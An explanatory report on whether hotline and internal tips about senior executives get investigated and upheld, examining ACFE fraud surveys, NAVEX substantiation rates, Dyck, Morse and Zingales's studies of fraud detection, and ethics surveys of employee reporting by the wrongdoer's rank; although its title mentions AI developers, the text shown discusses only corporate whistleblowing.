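# Whether hotline tips about senior executives get investigated and substantiated: the evidence, and what it predicts for AI developers

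## The path of an internal tip and what the published rates measure

A hotline is an organisation's formal channel for reporting misconduct by telephone, web form or email. Staff are the main users, but suppliers and customers often have access too, and many hotlines accept anonymous reports. A tip is a report made through a hotline or directly to a manager, lawyer or auditor in the organisation. More than 90% of US firms with at least 1,000 employees have a hotline, and supplying hotlines is an $18 billion a year industry, according to a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article summarised by The D&O Diary, a law blog.

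The arrangement can create a conflict of interest when the accused is a senior executive, meaning the chief executive or one of the officers just below. The compliance officer who reads the tip and the lawyer who decides whether to investigate it may work for the accused. Several organizations publish figures on what happens to tips, but each figure covers only part of the process from misconduct to consequences and is easily mistaken for a measure of the whole.

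### Why US listed companies have hotlines

After the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 301 of the Act concerns the audit committee, the committee of a company's board that oversees its accounts and its auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, turned section 301 into a detailed rule in 2003. The current text is in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It obliges each audit committee to establish procedures for:

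- receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing;
- letting employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

An exchange may not list a company that fails to comply.

The SEC wrote the rule with senior management in mind. It reasoned that an audit committee depends on management for much of its information, but management may lack the incentive to report its own questionable practices, and employees may keep quiet for fear of reprisal. To give the committee some independence, the rule bars its members from taking consulting fees from the company, lets it hire its own lawyers, and requires the company to pay for them. The SEC worried that a committee and advisers who relied on management for money would be less willing to confront it.

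In principle, the rule suits tips about a chief executive, but it is narrow. It covers only accounting and auditing, so it excludes a tip that the chief executive harasses staff or concealed a safety problem, unless the tip also involves accounting or auditing. It also excludes companies with no listed securities, however large they are. The SEC deliberately left the procedures to each committee. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules address what the committee must do with a complaint after receiving it. A committee can comply, for example, by having the company's own lawyers read complaints first.

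### The stages of a tip

1. Someone sees or suspects misconduct.
2. That person decides whether to report it, and to whom.
3. Someone in the organisation receives the tip and sorts it.
4. Someone with the authority to do so opens an investigation, or does not.
5. The investigator reaches a finding.
6. The organisation punishes the accused, or does not.
7. The reporter suffers for having reported, or does not.

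The last stage can come earlier, because reprisals can begin as soon as anyone guesses who the reporter was, even before an investigation starts.

A senior executive can affect all seven stages, and the first two without taking any action. Executives decide who attends meetings and who sees accounts, so few people witness what they do, and those who do tend to be close subordinates with a lot to lose. Many people who report also bypass the hotline and tell someone directly. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that they most often told their direct supervisor (32%), who may be the accused if the person reporting works for a senior executive.

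Sorting is less visible and probably matters more. Many companies pay an outside vendor to take the call, but the vendor passes the report to somebody inside, who decides what sort of problem it is. A tip classed as a personnel matter goes to human resources, while one classed as accounting should go to the audit committee. Unless a company arranges otherwise, information seems to go to management. ACFE found that once a fraud had come to light, organisations alerted management in 64% of cases, the board in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%. Those cases involve perpetrators of every rank, and a board would not be expected to hear about every minor fraud, so the figures do not show what happens when the suspect is an executive.

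The decision to investigate often falls to the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit. *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Institute of Internal Auditors Research Foundation, 2008) calls this role "politically complex" because its holder supports both executive management and the audit committee. Directors also have a stake in the outcome, since they usually appointed the chief executive and a scandal reflects on their judgement.

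During an investigation, the accused executive may control the documents, the budget and the witnesses' careers. An investigator who gets no cooperation can close the case for lack of information without clearing anyone, and this outcome matters a great deal for the published rates. The chief executive can usually decide whether and how to punish other officers, but only the board can remove the chief executive.

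People who report may also face retaliation. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), a large hotline vendor's yearly statistics, defines retaliation as any action to punish an employee for reporting or taking part in an investigation, or to dissuade them from doing either. According to the report, most retaliation claims concern a manager or someone else with power over the reporter. A chief executive has that power over the entire staff.

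### Four rates and what each divides by what

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection share | Frauds that a given method, such as a tip, first exposed | All frauds that came to light |
| Investigation rate | Reports that led someone to open an investigation | All reports received |
| Substantiation rate | Reports that proved wholly or partly correct | Reports that ended in a finding |
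| Retaliation rate | Reporters who say they suffered punishment or mistreatment for reporting | Everyone who reported |

The detection share is the easiest rate to misread, because it is a percentage of discovered frauds, not of tips. Suppose a company discovers 100 frauds, 40 of them through tips. The detection share of tips is 40% whether staff sent in 50 tips, of which four in five exposed a fraud, or 400, of which one in ten did. Someone deciding whether to report therefore can't use it to estimate the odds that a tip will expose a fraud. It also leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered.

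The investigation rate and the substantiation rate do run forwards, and it is tempting to multiply them to get the share of all reports that the organisation upholds. This works only with a further term in between, the share of investigations that reach a finding at all. NAVEX leaves that term out of its substantiation rate. With S for wholly substantiated reports, P for partly substantiated and U for unsubstantiated, its formula is:

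substantiation rate = (S + P) / (S + P + U)

NAVEX's formula leaves cases closed for "insufficient information" out of both the numerator and the denominator. In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, investigators find 20 wholly correct, 10 partly correct and 40 incorrect, and close 30 for insufficient information. The formula gives 30 / 70, or 43%, although only 30% of all the reports were found wholly or partly correct.

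The exclusion is reasonable, because a message that somebody in the warehouse is stealing, with no name and no date, is hardly a false report, and counting it as one would make reporters look less reliable than they are. But suppose a company receives 100 hypothetical reports about senior executives, and witnesses will not talk. Investigators uphold 15, reject 20 and close 65 for insufficient information. The substantiation rate is 15 / 35, which is again 43%, although half as many reports were upheld as before. **A company can therefore have a normal substantiation rate even if its channel mostly fails when reports concern senior executives.** Anyone assessing a company's own figures should ask how many cases closed without a finding, and what ranks the people in those cases held.

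The numerator also includes tips that are only partly confirmed. For example, a tip that the finance chief invented revenue and overclaimed expenses counts as substantiated even if only the expenses claim holds up. NAVEX also warns that organisations often mark a case closed on the day it arrives, while another department is still working on it.

NAVEX's headline rate, 44% for 2025, is the median of individual organisations' rates, which makes it a better guide to a typical organisation than to a typical report. Its rates for particular types of misconduct describe a typical report better, because they pool the reports of all organisations. The two methods can give very different results. If company A upholds 8 of 10 reports, company B 8 of 20 and company C 200 of 1,000, the median rate is 40% and the pooled rate is 21%, because C supplies nearly all the reports.

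The retaliation rate comes from asking reporters what happened to them, and two other figures can be mistaken for it. One is the substantiation rate of retaliation reports, which NAVEX also publishes. The other is the success rate of complaints filed with OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which prohibits retaliation against employees who report fraud. Both figures count only people who complained about retaliation. They leave out a reporter who lost a promotion and said nothing, so a low success rate for complaints is not evidence that retaliation is rare.

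### Who produces the figures, and what they sell

Almost all the numbers come from five kinds of source, and most of the producers have something to sell.

Surveys of investigators cover only finished cases. ACFE, the main producer of these surveys, certifies fraud examiners, and its report includes advice on how to "sell fraud prevention to management and clients". That commercial interest worries me less than the entry requirement, which admits a case only if the investigation is complete and the examiner is reasonably sure who did it. This creates a selection effect, meaning that the cases in the dataset are not typical of all cases. The dataset excludes the failures that matter most, such as a tip about a chief executive that the company quietly shelved.

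Hotline vendors have records of far more tips, including many that came to nothing. NAVEX sells hotline and case-tracking software and services, as well as custom versions of its benchmarks. Its 2026 report covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees, which received 2.37 million reports during 2025, 82% of them from North America. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so it misses companies where staff are too frightened to use the hotline, as well as those that are just small. It breaks the reports down by type of misconduct, channel, company size, ownership and kind of reporter, but not by the rank of the accused, so its averages combine tips about chief executives with complaints about shift supervisors.

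Vendors' databases also depend on what their customers choose to record. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, note that managers may see such a system as a liability because opponents could subpoena its records in a lawsuit, so firms probably differ in how much they use it. Differences between vendors also suggest that recording practices matter. Web forms bring in 71% of reports at Safecall (2026), a British vendor, against 34% at NAVEX, which also counts conversations with managers if the customer logs them.

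Only employee surveys reach people who saw misconduct but didn't report it. They are also the natural source for a retaliation rate. But nobody checks the answers, so respondents decide for themselves what counts as misconduct or retaliation. A survey of current staff also misses anyone the company has already pushed out. The National Business Ethics Survey is a long-running American example. AACMI's *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* cites its 2011 edition while arguing that hotlines have mostly failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive or finance chief. The nonprofit that produced the survey later became part of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, which sells memberships and training to compliance staff.

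An experiment can hold the tip constant, which no database allows. Eugene Soltes of Harvard sent four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. The study appeared first as a working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, and then in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). Because an invented tip has no real wrongdoer behind it, this kind of test can measure whether a firm responds but not whether it would reach the right finding. Such tests also have ethical limits. In *Misinformation, Misrepresentation and Miscalculations*, NAVEX attacked a later project of the same type for drawing investigators away from real cases. NAVEX sells the product being tested, but its objection is fair and makes a large trial with fake accusations against real chief executives unlikely.

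Other experimenters give professionals a hypothetical tip and ask what they would do. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes work by James Hunton and Jacob Rose in which audit committee members found anonymous tips less credible than identical tips from named sources, especially when the tip threatened directors' reputations. That result needs independent confirmation because Bentley University, Hunton's employer, later concluded that he had fabricated data in other studies.

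Official watchdogs have no product to sell. In the United States the best known are inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government bodies. The SEC has its own, and the U.S. Code's *Additional duties of Inspector General* requires that official to run a hotline for the agency's staff and keep their identities confidential. Success rates from government may overstate what a company would achieve, because an inspector general has a legal mandate to investigate the agency's leadership and a corporate compliance officer does not. However, some watchdogs count complaints about senior officials separately, so they are among the few sources of data on the rank of the accused.

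## How often tips expose fraud, including fraud by executives

The most quoted figure about tips is that they expose 43% of frauds. It comes from the 2026 report by ACFE, and its meaning depends on how ACFE gathered the cases. Between July and September 2025 it ran an online survey open to certified fraud examiners. Each respondent described one case of occupational fraud, the largest that he or she had investigated since January 2024. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. A case counted only if:

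- someone had defrauded the organisation they worked for;
- the investigation took place between January 2024 and September 2025;
- the investigation was finished;
- the examiner was reasonably sure who did it.

Of the respondents, 59% investigate fraud in-house, 22% work for firms that investigate it for clients, and 17% work in law enforcement.

Asking respondents for their largest case biases the sample toward large frauds. About 29% of them had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years, and each contributed only one, so most small thefts are left out. Because executives tend to steal larger sums, the sample probably overstates their share of fraudsters. ACFE's definition also covers only people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. It excludes a chief executive who hides a safety defect to protect the company's sales.

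### What tips expose, and what executive fraud costs

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey worldwide, well ahead of internal audit (15%) and management review (13%), the next most common methods of detection. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds (55% of 43%). In the United States and Canada, tips from all sources exposed 36% of frauds, noticeably less than worldwide.

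In ACFE's *2008 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, only 31% of the tips that exposed a fraud came through a hotline or other formal channel. Fewer than half of the organisations had such a channel at the time, so the share may well be higher now.

The 2026 results differ sharply with the rank of the perpetrator:

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
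|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

The typical executive fraud cost nine and a half times as much as the typical employee fraud. Executives took about 3.3 times as much per month and kept going about 2.9 times as long, which together account for the whole gap. Executive frauds cost more across editions of ACFE's report, though the size of the gap varies. The median loss from owners and executives was $900,000 in the *2004 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, $600,000 in the *2020 Report to the Nations* and $337,000 in the *Report to the Nations 2022*.

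For judging a reporting channel, a fraud's duration matters more than the amount lost. Suppose every fraud continues until someone catches it, and the chance of that is the same each month. The median of 8 months for employees' frauds then implies a chance of about 8% a month, and the median of 23 months for executives' frauds implies about 3%. On this crude model, an executive's fraud is a little over a third as likely as an employee's to be caught in any given month. The real difference could be larger, since the medians leave out frauds that nobody has caught yet.

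ACFE's "owner/executive" category includes both the proprietor of a ten-person shop and the chief executive of a listed company, and ACFE does not separate them. The proprietor has no board to answer to and often no hotline.

### How executive frauds come to light

The 2008 edition is old but still useful because it breaks down detection methods by rank, which the 2026 report does not. Respondents could name more than one method, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

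| How the fraud first came to light | All cases | Owner/executive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Internal controls | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| By accident | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| Internal audit | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| External audit | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Police | 3.2% | 3.4% |

The 2004 edition likewise reported that tips identified over half of the frauds by owners and executives. The figures do not show that tips are especially effective at exposing fraud at the top of an organisation.

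The gap in tips is only five or six points, which could easily be chance, since the percentages in the right-hand column are consistent with a group of only about 178 cases. The differences for internal controls and external audit are harder to dismiss, and they make sense. ACFE points out that top-level people are well placed to override controls, while an external auditor does not work for them in the same way.

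The larger problem is that the detection share of tips can rise because other methods expose fewer frauds. Suppose that, of every 100 frauds, tips expose 30 and other methods expose 35. The detection share of tips is 30 / 65, or 46%. Suppose also that, of every 100 executive frauds, tips expose 15 and other methods expose 14. The share is then 15 / 29, or 52%. **These invented numbers reproduce ACFE's two percentages, yet tips are only half as likely to expose an executive's fraud as a fraud in general.** Other invented numbers would give the same percentages with tips equally likely to expose fraud at every rank, so we can't use the detection share to determine whether tips work less well against executives.

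The 2008 table does support the narrower point that if internal controls and internal audit catch fewer executives, an organisation depends more on people willing to speak up, and a weak hotline does it more harm.

### The executive frauds that never reach the survey

The entry conditions for ACFE's survey exclude tips that a company quietly shelves. They also exclude cases in which the board stops an investigation when the executive agrees to resign, or in which witnesses refuse to talk and the examiner cannot say with any confidence who was responsible.

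The same things happen to tips about junior staff, but there is less reason to expect them, because a warehouse clerk cannot cut the investigator's budget. The missing cases are therefore probably mostly about executives. If companies received ten true tips about clerks and ten about executives, they might finish nine of the investigations into clerks and two of those into executives. At most eleven cases could then enter the survey, and the tip would have worked in every one. The survey would miss the nine failures, eight of them about executives. If all eleven finished cases were recorded, executives would make up 18% of them, close to ACFE's actual 16%, although they committed half of the frauds.

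Nobody knows whether the true numbers are similar to these. The rule about the largest case has the opposite effect, increasing the share of executives, and we can't tell from the published data which effect is stronger. The 16% is therefore a poor guide to how often executives commit fraud. The survey probably also under-represents inquiries into chief executives, because boards often give those to outside law firms and only 1% of ACFE's respondents are mainly lawyers.

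The loss and duration figures are less affected, since they describe cases that came to light. But they still cover only executives whom an organisation was able and willing to investigate fully, even if it then dismissed them less often than it dismissed junior staff.

### Whether hotlines reduce losses

ACFE also reports that frauds at organisations with formal reporting channels had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, against $150,000 and 17 months at organisations without them. (Another table in the same report gives 12 months instead of 11.) If hotlines caused the difference in losses, they would cut the median loss by a third.

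There are good reasons to doubt that hotlines cause all of the reduction in losses associated with them. All 18 anti-fraud measures that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. The average reduction was 37%, and hotlines were slightly below that. A written code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction. It is much more likely that organisations without a code are badly run in other ways than that the document itself halves the cost of fraud. Rewards for whistleblowers, which should produce more tips if anything does, were associated with a reduction of only 7%.

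The two groups differ most obviously in size. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Those rates, combined with the number of cases in each size group, suggest that about three-fifths of the victims without a hotline had fewer than 100 employees, compared with roughly 7% of the victims with one. The comparison is therefore largely between small organisations and larger ones. Small organisations also lack most other defences. Only 38% had an internal audit department, compared with 92% of larger organisations.

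Size probably does not explain the whole gap, though, because the median loss at organisations with fewer than 100 employees was $126,000, not far above the $100,000 to $123,000 at larger ones. The hotline, the other controls, or better management generally could explain the rest.

A hotline could also lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose an organisation without a hotline discovers three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000, so the median is $150,000. It then installs a hotline, which brings in reports of two more frauds, of $20,000 and $50,000, that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The median of the five is $100,000, although the original three losses are unchanged. Finding small frauds is worthwhile, but it is a different benefit from the one the headline comparison suggests.

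In ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), tips exposed 46% of frauds at organisations with hotlines and 30% at those without. This is better evidence that hotlines have an effect, because a working hotline should increase tips. But the organisations differ in other ways, which weakens this comparison too. It seems reasonable to believe that hotlines bring in more useful tips, but to remain unsure how much money they save.

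None of these comparisons isolates executives. The nearest thing in the 2026 report concerns fraud awareness training, not hotlines. Frauds by owners lasted a median of 18 months where the organisation trained its staff and 24 months where it did not, and the median losses were less than half as large. Small businesses rarely provide training, so the same doubts apply. **No ACFE figure shows that having a hotline shortens or shrinks a fraud by a chief executive.**

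### Who exposed fraud at large US companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) starts instead from frauds that became public and works backwards to the person who exposed them. It covers US companies with more than $750 million in assets, a sample much closer than ACFE's to the companies whose chief executives matter to the public.

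The three economists began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They dropped small and foreign companies, suits that judges dismissed, and settlements below $3 million, which often indicate a case with little merit. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They are called "alleged" because nearly all such suits settle without an admission. For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to find out whose actions first led to its exposure. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the event they had identified.

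They credited whoever exposed a fraud first, so for Enron they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Sherron Watkins. The press called Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the scandal was already emerging when her information came out.

In 64 of the 216 cases, or 30%, the company itself brought the fraud to light. The vast majority of those cases followed a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring. The threat of a whistleblower did not usually appear to be the trigger, so these cases are limited evidence that internal channels work.

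Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Financial analysts account for most of the remainder. Employees have the largest share, but their 17% of 152 cases is only about 26, or 12% of all 216. That is half the 24% that employee tips account for in ACFE's survey.

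Part of the difference comes from which cases each study can count. If an employee uses the hotline and the company stops the fraud before the public hears of it, the case can appear in ACFE's data but not in a collection of lawsuits. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some of the journalists and analysts they credited may have had a secret tip from an employee. So 17% probably understates what employees contribute. The figure is still sobering, because many employees must have been in a position to notice such large frauds at large companies.

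Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for other features of the industries. If healthcare employees are no better informed than employees elsewhere, many people in other industries knew something and kept quiet. They had reason to keep quiet, since most of the named employee whistleblowers said their jobs had suffered.

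Legal protection for whistleblowers had less visible effect. The study compared cases before and after the reforms that followed Enron. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%, but the study found no evidence that the new whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made any difference. The period after the reforms was short, so this is only weak evidence that protection does not work.

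Auditors have their own reasons to be cautious about exposing fraud. Half of those who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose client committed fraud and who did not reveal it. This makes external audit less likely to make up for a hotline that fails against executives.

### How often accounting fraud involves the chief executive

Owners and executives committed one in six of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but top executives are implicated far more often in the accounting frauds that the SEC investigates. The main source is *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007*, a study by COSO, a body sponsored by US accounting and finance associations. According to IAS Plus' *Study of 347 accounting frauds in the United States* (2010), it covered 347 alleged cases that the SEC investigated, most of them from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect.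 The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both for some level of involvement in 89% of the cases.

An earlier COSO study, covering 1987 to 1997, found that the SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 83% of cases. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the study's cases and the finance chief in 43%. A quarter of the companies had no audit committee, and most of the existing committees met about once a year.

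These percentages have their own selection effect, because the SEC chooses its cases and has good reason to pursue those in which it can hold a prominent person responsible. "Some level of involvement" is also broader than having planned the fraud. Even so, a large gap between 89% and 16% is to be expected, because a warehouse worker can steal stock, but inventing a company's profits usually takes someone with authority over the accounts.

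Audit committees of US listed companies must accept complaints about accounting. When such a complaint is serious and true, the accused will therefore very often be the chief executive or the finance chief. A channel could competently handle hundreds of reports a year about people below those two and still fail in most of the cases for which Congress required it.

### How much fraud nobody detects

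The figures so far cover only frauds that were caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including Enron. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, these clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers, had strong reason to look hard for hidden fraud. The clients had not foreseen the collapse, so they could not have behaved better in anticipation.

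The reasoning starts from a simple identity. Let F mean that a company is committing fraud. Then:

Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) / Pr(caught | F)

Public records reveal the numerator on the right. The denominator, the chance that a fraud is caught, is the unknown. Two assumptions make it possible to calculate it:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
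2. After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud among Andersen's former clients.

If both hold, the chance of detection in normal times is the rate of revealed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Alexander Dyck said the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud. That would mean a third of frauds are detected in normal times.

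The paper's best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Depending on the definition of fraud, the estimate ranges from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took enforcement action over accounts. The paper also infers that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. Despite the firm's reputation, its clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The estimate also assumes that the new auditors and everyone else found every fraud, which is surely false. If they found only 80% of the frauds, the chance of detection in normal times would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26, so the one-third is best read as an upper limit.

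If a third of frauds are detected, and ACFE's figure of 43% exposed by tips applies to them, then tips expose about 14% of all frauds. Using the ends of the confidence interval gives 10% and 19%.

This is only an illustration, because the two datasets cover different kinds of fraud and organisations. ACFE's cases come from organisations of every size in 143 countries and territories, and 90% of them involve the theft or misuse of assets. The one-third estimate concerns misleading statements by large US listed companies around the year 2000, and a fraud counts as detected only if it became public. Some of the "undetected" two-thirds may therefore have ended without publicity after a tip to the audit committee. Tips may not account for the same share of detected frauds in both populations.

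For large listed companies, combining the two studies by Dyck and colleagues gives a more consistent estimate. Employees exposed 12% of the 216 public frauds. If one third of frauds become public, employees exposed 4% of all frauds, or nearly 6% using the higher estimate of 47% for securities fraud in general. These figures are too low if some employees' tips ended frauds privately or reached the press in secret, but they suggest that 14% may be too high for the kind of fraud that senior executives commit.

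Like the detection share, the 14% is a percentage of frauds, not of tips, so a prospective reporter can't use it as the chance that a report will expose a fraud. It also doesn't show why the other frauds stayed hidden. Suppose 100 of 300 frauds come to light, 43 of them through tips. The 43% and the 14% are the same whether staff reported 60 of the 300 frauds or 200. But the chance that a report exposed the fraud was about 72% if they reported 60, and about 22% if they reported 200. In the first case, the main problem is that staff don't report most frauds, and the remedy is to persuade more people to report. In the second, people are reporting, but the organisation is ignoring or burying what they say.

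## Whether employees report senior people

In surveys, most employees who see misconduct say they told someone about it, and they are only somewhat less likely to do so when a senior manager is responsible. But they usually tell their own supervisor, who can do little about an executive.

### How many witnesses report what they see

The longest series of surveys comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), which took over the National Business Ethics Survey from the Ethics Resource Center. According to the Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), the survey has asked since 2000 whether people saw misconduct and whether they reported it to an appropriate person who could help. Telling a manager privately therefore counts as a report.

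The newest US figures are in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), which covers 2,845 employees of for-profit companies. In 2023, 46% of them had observed misconduct, and 64% of those reported it. The reporting rate was 75% in 2017 and 71% in 2020, and it is now back to about its 2013 level. Reporting fell for all 21 types of misconduct in the survey, including a 35% fall for falsified financial information, which often involves senior executives.

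Published reporting rates vary widely. Gallup found that 43% of employees with first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour had reported it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), based on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, puts the figure at half. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Stat of the Week* (2022), which uses the same 2020 survey as the 71% figure, says that 86% of US witnesses reported "all or some" of what they saw. Someone who saw four kinds of misconduct and reported one would count towards the 86%.

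Reporting rates also differ between countries. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries and gives a median reporting rate of 72%, with 49% in Japan and 90% in India. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in what people count as misconduct and as reporting it, rather than in how willing they are to report. So the absolute rates mean little, and comparisons between groups who answered the same questions in the same country are more useful.

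### How much the wrongdoer's rank matters

The best comparison by rank is from the 2013 survey, so it is more than a decade old. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2014) reports a sample of 6,420 private-sector employees who worked at least 20 hours a week for a company of two or more people. About a quarter answered by telephone and the rest online. The two groups tended to answer differently, so the researchers weighted them equally. Large companies, including Walmart and Lockheed Martin, helped pay for the survey.

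Of these employees, 41% had seen misconduct in the previous year. They attributed 60% of it to people with some managerial authority and 24% to senior managers. Corporate Compliance Insights gives the shares for the ranks in between, and the Ethics Research Center's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) shows what witnesses did:

| Who committed the misconduct | Share of observed misconduct | Witnesses who reported it | Reporters who went to the government |
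|---|---|---|---|
| Non-manager | 40% | 67% | 8% |
| Supervisor | 17% | 62% | 12% |
| Middle manager | 19% | 59% | 15% |
| Senior manager | 24% | 59% | 17% |

The reporting rate is eight percentage points lower at the top than at the bottom. If the groups were about as large as the other figures imply, chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points, based on a simple calculation that ignores the survey's weighting. The difference between supervisors and senior managers is small enough to be due to chance.

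Eight points is less than one might expect. Multiplying the second column by the third for each rank and adding the results gives 63%, which matches the survey's overall reporting rate. Senior managers account for about 14 of those 63 points. **If witnesses' reluctance to report were all that protected senior managers, about 23% of reports would concern them, almost the same as their 24% share of observed misconduct.** A company whose hotline receives hardly any reports about its leaders should not assume that staff are simply too frightened to tell anyone. Staff may be reporting elsewhere, or nobody may be seeing the misconduct.

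This result has several limitations. The survey's "senior manager" could be the owner of a five-person firm, and the misconduct ranges from breaches of internet policy to fraud. The survey also covers only misconduct that someone noticed. Even among those who saw something and kept quiet, 23% said they had not thought at the time that it was misconduct. Employees seem especially likely to miss misconduct by senior people, because the offence may be an accounting judgement or a decision not to tell the board something, which looks like ordinary business to anyone who doesn't know all the facts.

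The number of witnesses probably matters more than how willing each of them is. If each witness reports with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n witnesses reports is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If three people see a colleague stealing and each has a 67% chance of reporting it, at least one will report it 96% of the time. An assistant who is the only witness to the chief executive's false expenses has a 59% chance of reporting them. Most of that difference comes from the number of witnesses, since three witnesses to the chief executive's conduct would produce at least one report 93% of the time. These calculations assume that witnesses act independently, but they talk to each other, they may all fear the same person, and some stay silent because they think somebody else has dealt with the problem. Still, an executive gains a good deal of protection by keeping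 the number of witnesses small, even if each witness is fairly brave.

### Whether people report grave misconduct more

Employees might be more willing to report a chief executive because much more is at stake. False accounts threaten a company's survival far more than a clerk's padded expenses do. This is plausible, and the 2013 figures do not refute it, because they compare reporting rates without controlling for how serious the misconduct was.

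But if it is right, rank deters people more than the table suggests. In an invented example, employees report 80% of the grave misconduct they see and 60% of the minor kind. If 35% of non-managers' misconduct is grave, the overall rate is 67%, as in the survey. If 70% of senior managers' misconduct is grave and rank makes no difference, employees should report 74% of it. They actually reported 59%, so rank would be lowering the rate by 15 points, nearly twice the observed gap of eight points. But if most of the misconduct people see from senior managers is bad temper and favouritism, rank might explain less than the eight points.

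The survey has some indirect evidence on how the stakes affect reporting. Witnesses reported 66% of misconduct by a single person but 57% of company-wide misconduct, and 65% of single incidents but 59% of ongoing problems, even though wider and longer-lasting misconduct does more harm. The Ethics Research Center suggests that employees feel helpless when wrongdoing is everywhere. However, a company-wide practice usually has a manager behind it, so these figures are not fully separate from the evidence on rank.

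Employees who reported misconduct were, however, about twice as likely to go to a public authority when it involved a senior manager as when it involved a non-manager. Of everyone who reported outside the company, 39% cited potential harm to people or the environment, which is what one would expect if people are motivated by how serious the misconduct is. But 50% said the problem was continuing, 45% did not trust the company and 40% feared for their jobs. Only 14% mentioned a monetary reward, although rewards seem to have mattered a lot in the large healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

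More serious misconduct probably makes some employees more willing to act, and some of them report it outside the company. These surveys don't show that seriousness outweighs the accused's rank when employees decide whether to report internally.

### Why witnesses stay silent

Employees who don't report mainly cite fear and futility, which seem to be about equally common. In the 2013 survey, 53% of non-reporters cited fear, experience or knowledge of retaliation. Among non-reporters at companies with ethics training, 52% cited disbelief that the company would take corrective action, as did 62% at companies without it. Gallup's percentages are much lower, but the two reasons are again about equally common: 22% thought nobody would act, 20% feared retaliation, and 9% had reported something before and regretted it.

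A third of workers still feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct, according to *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a poll of more than 1,000 Americans by the law firm Outten & Golden.

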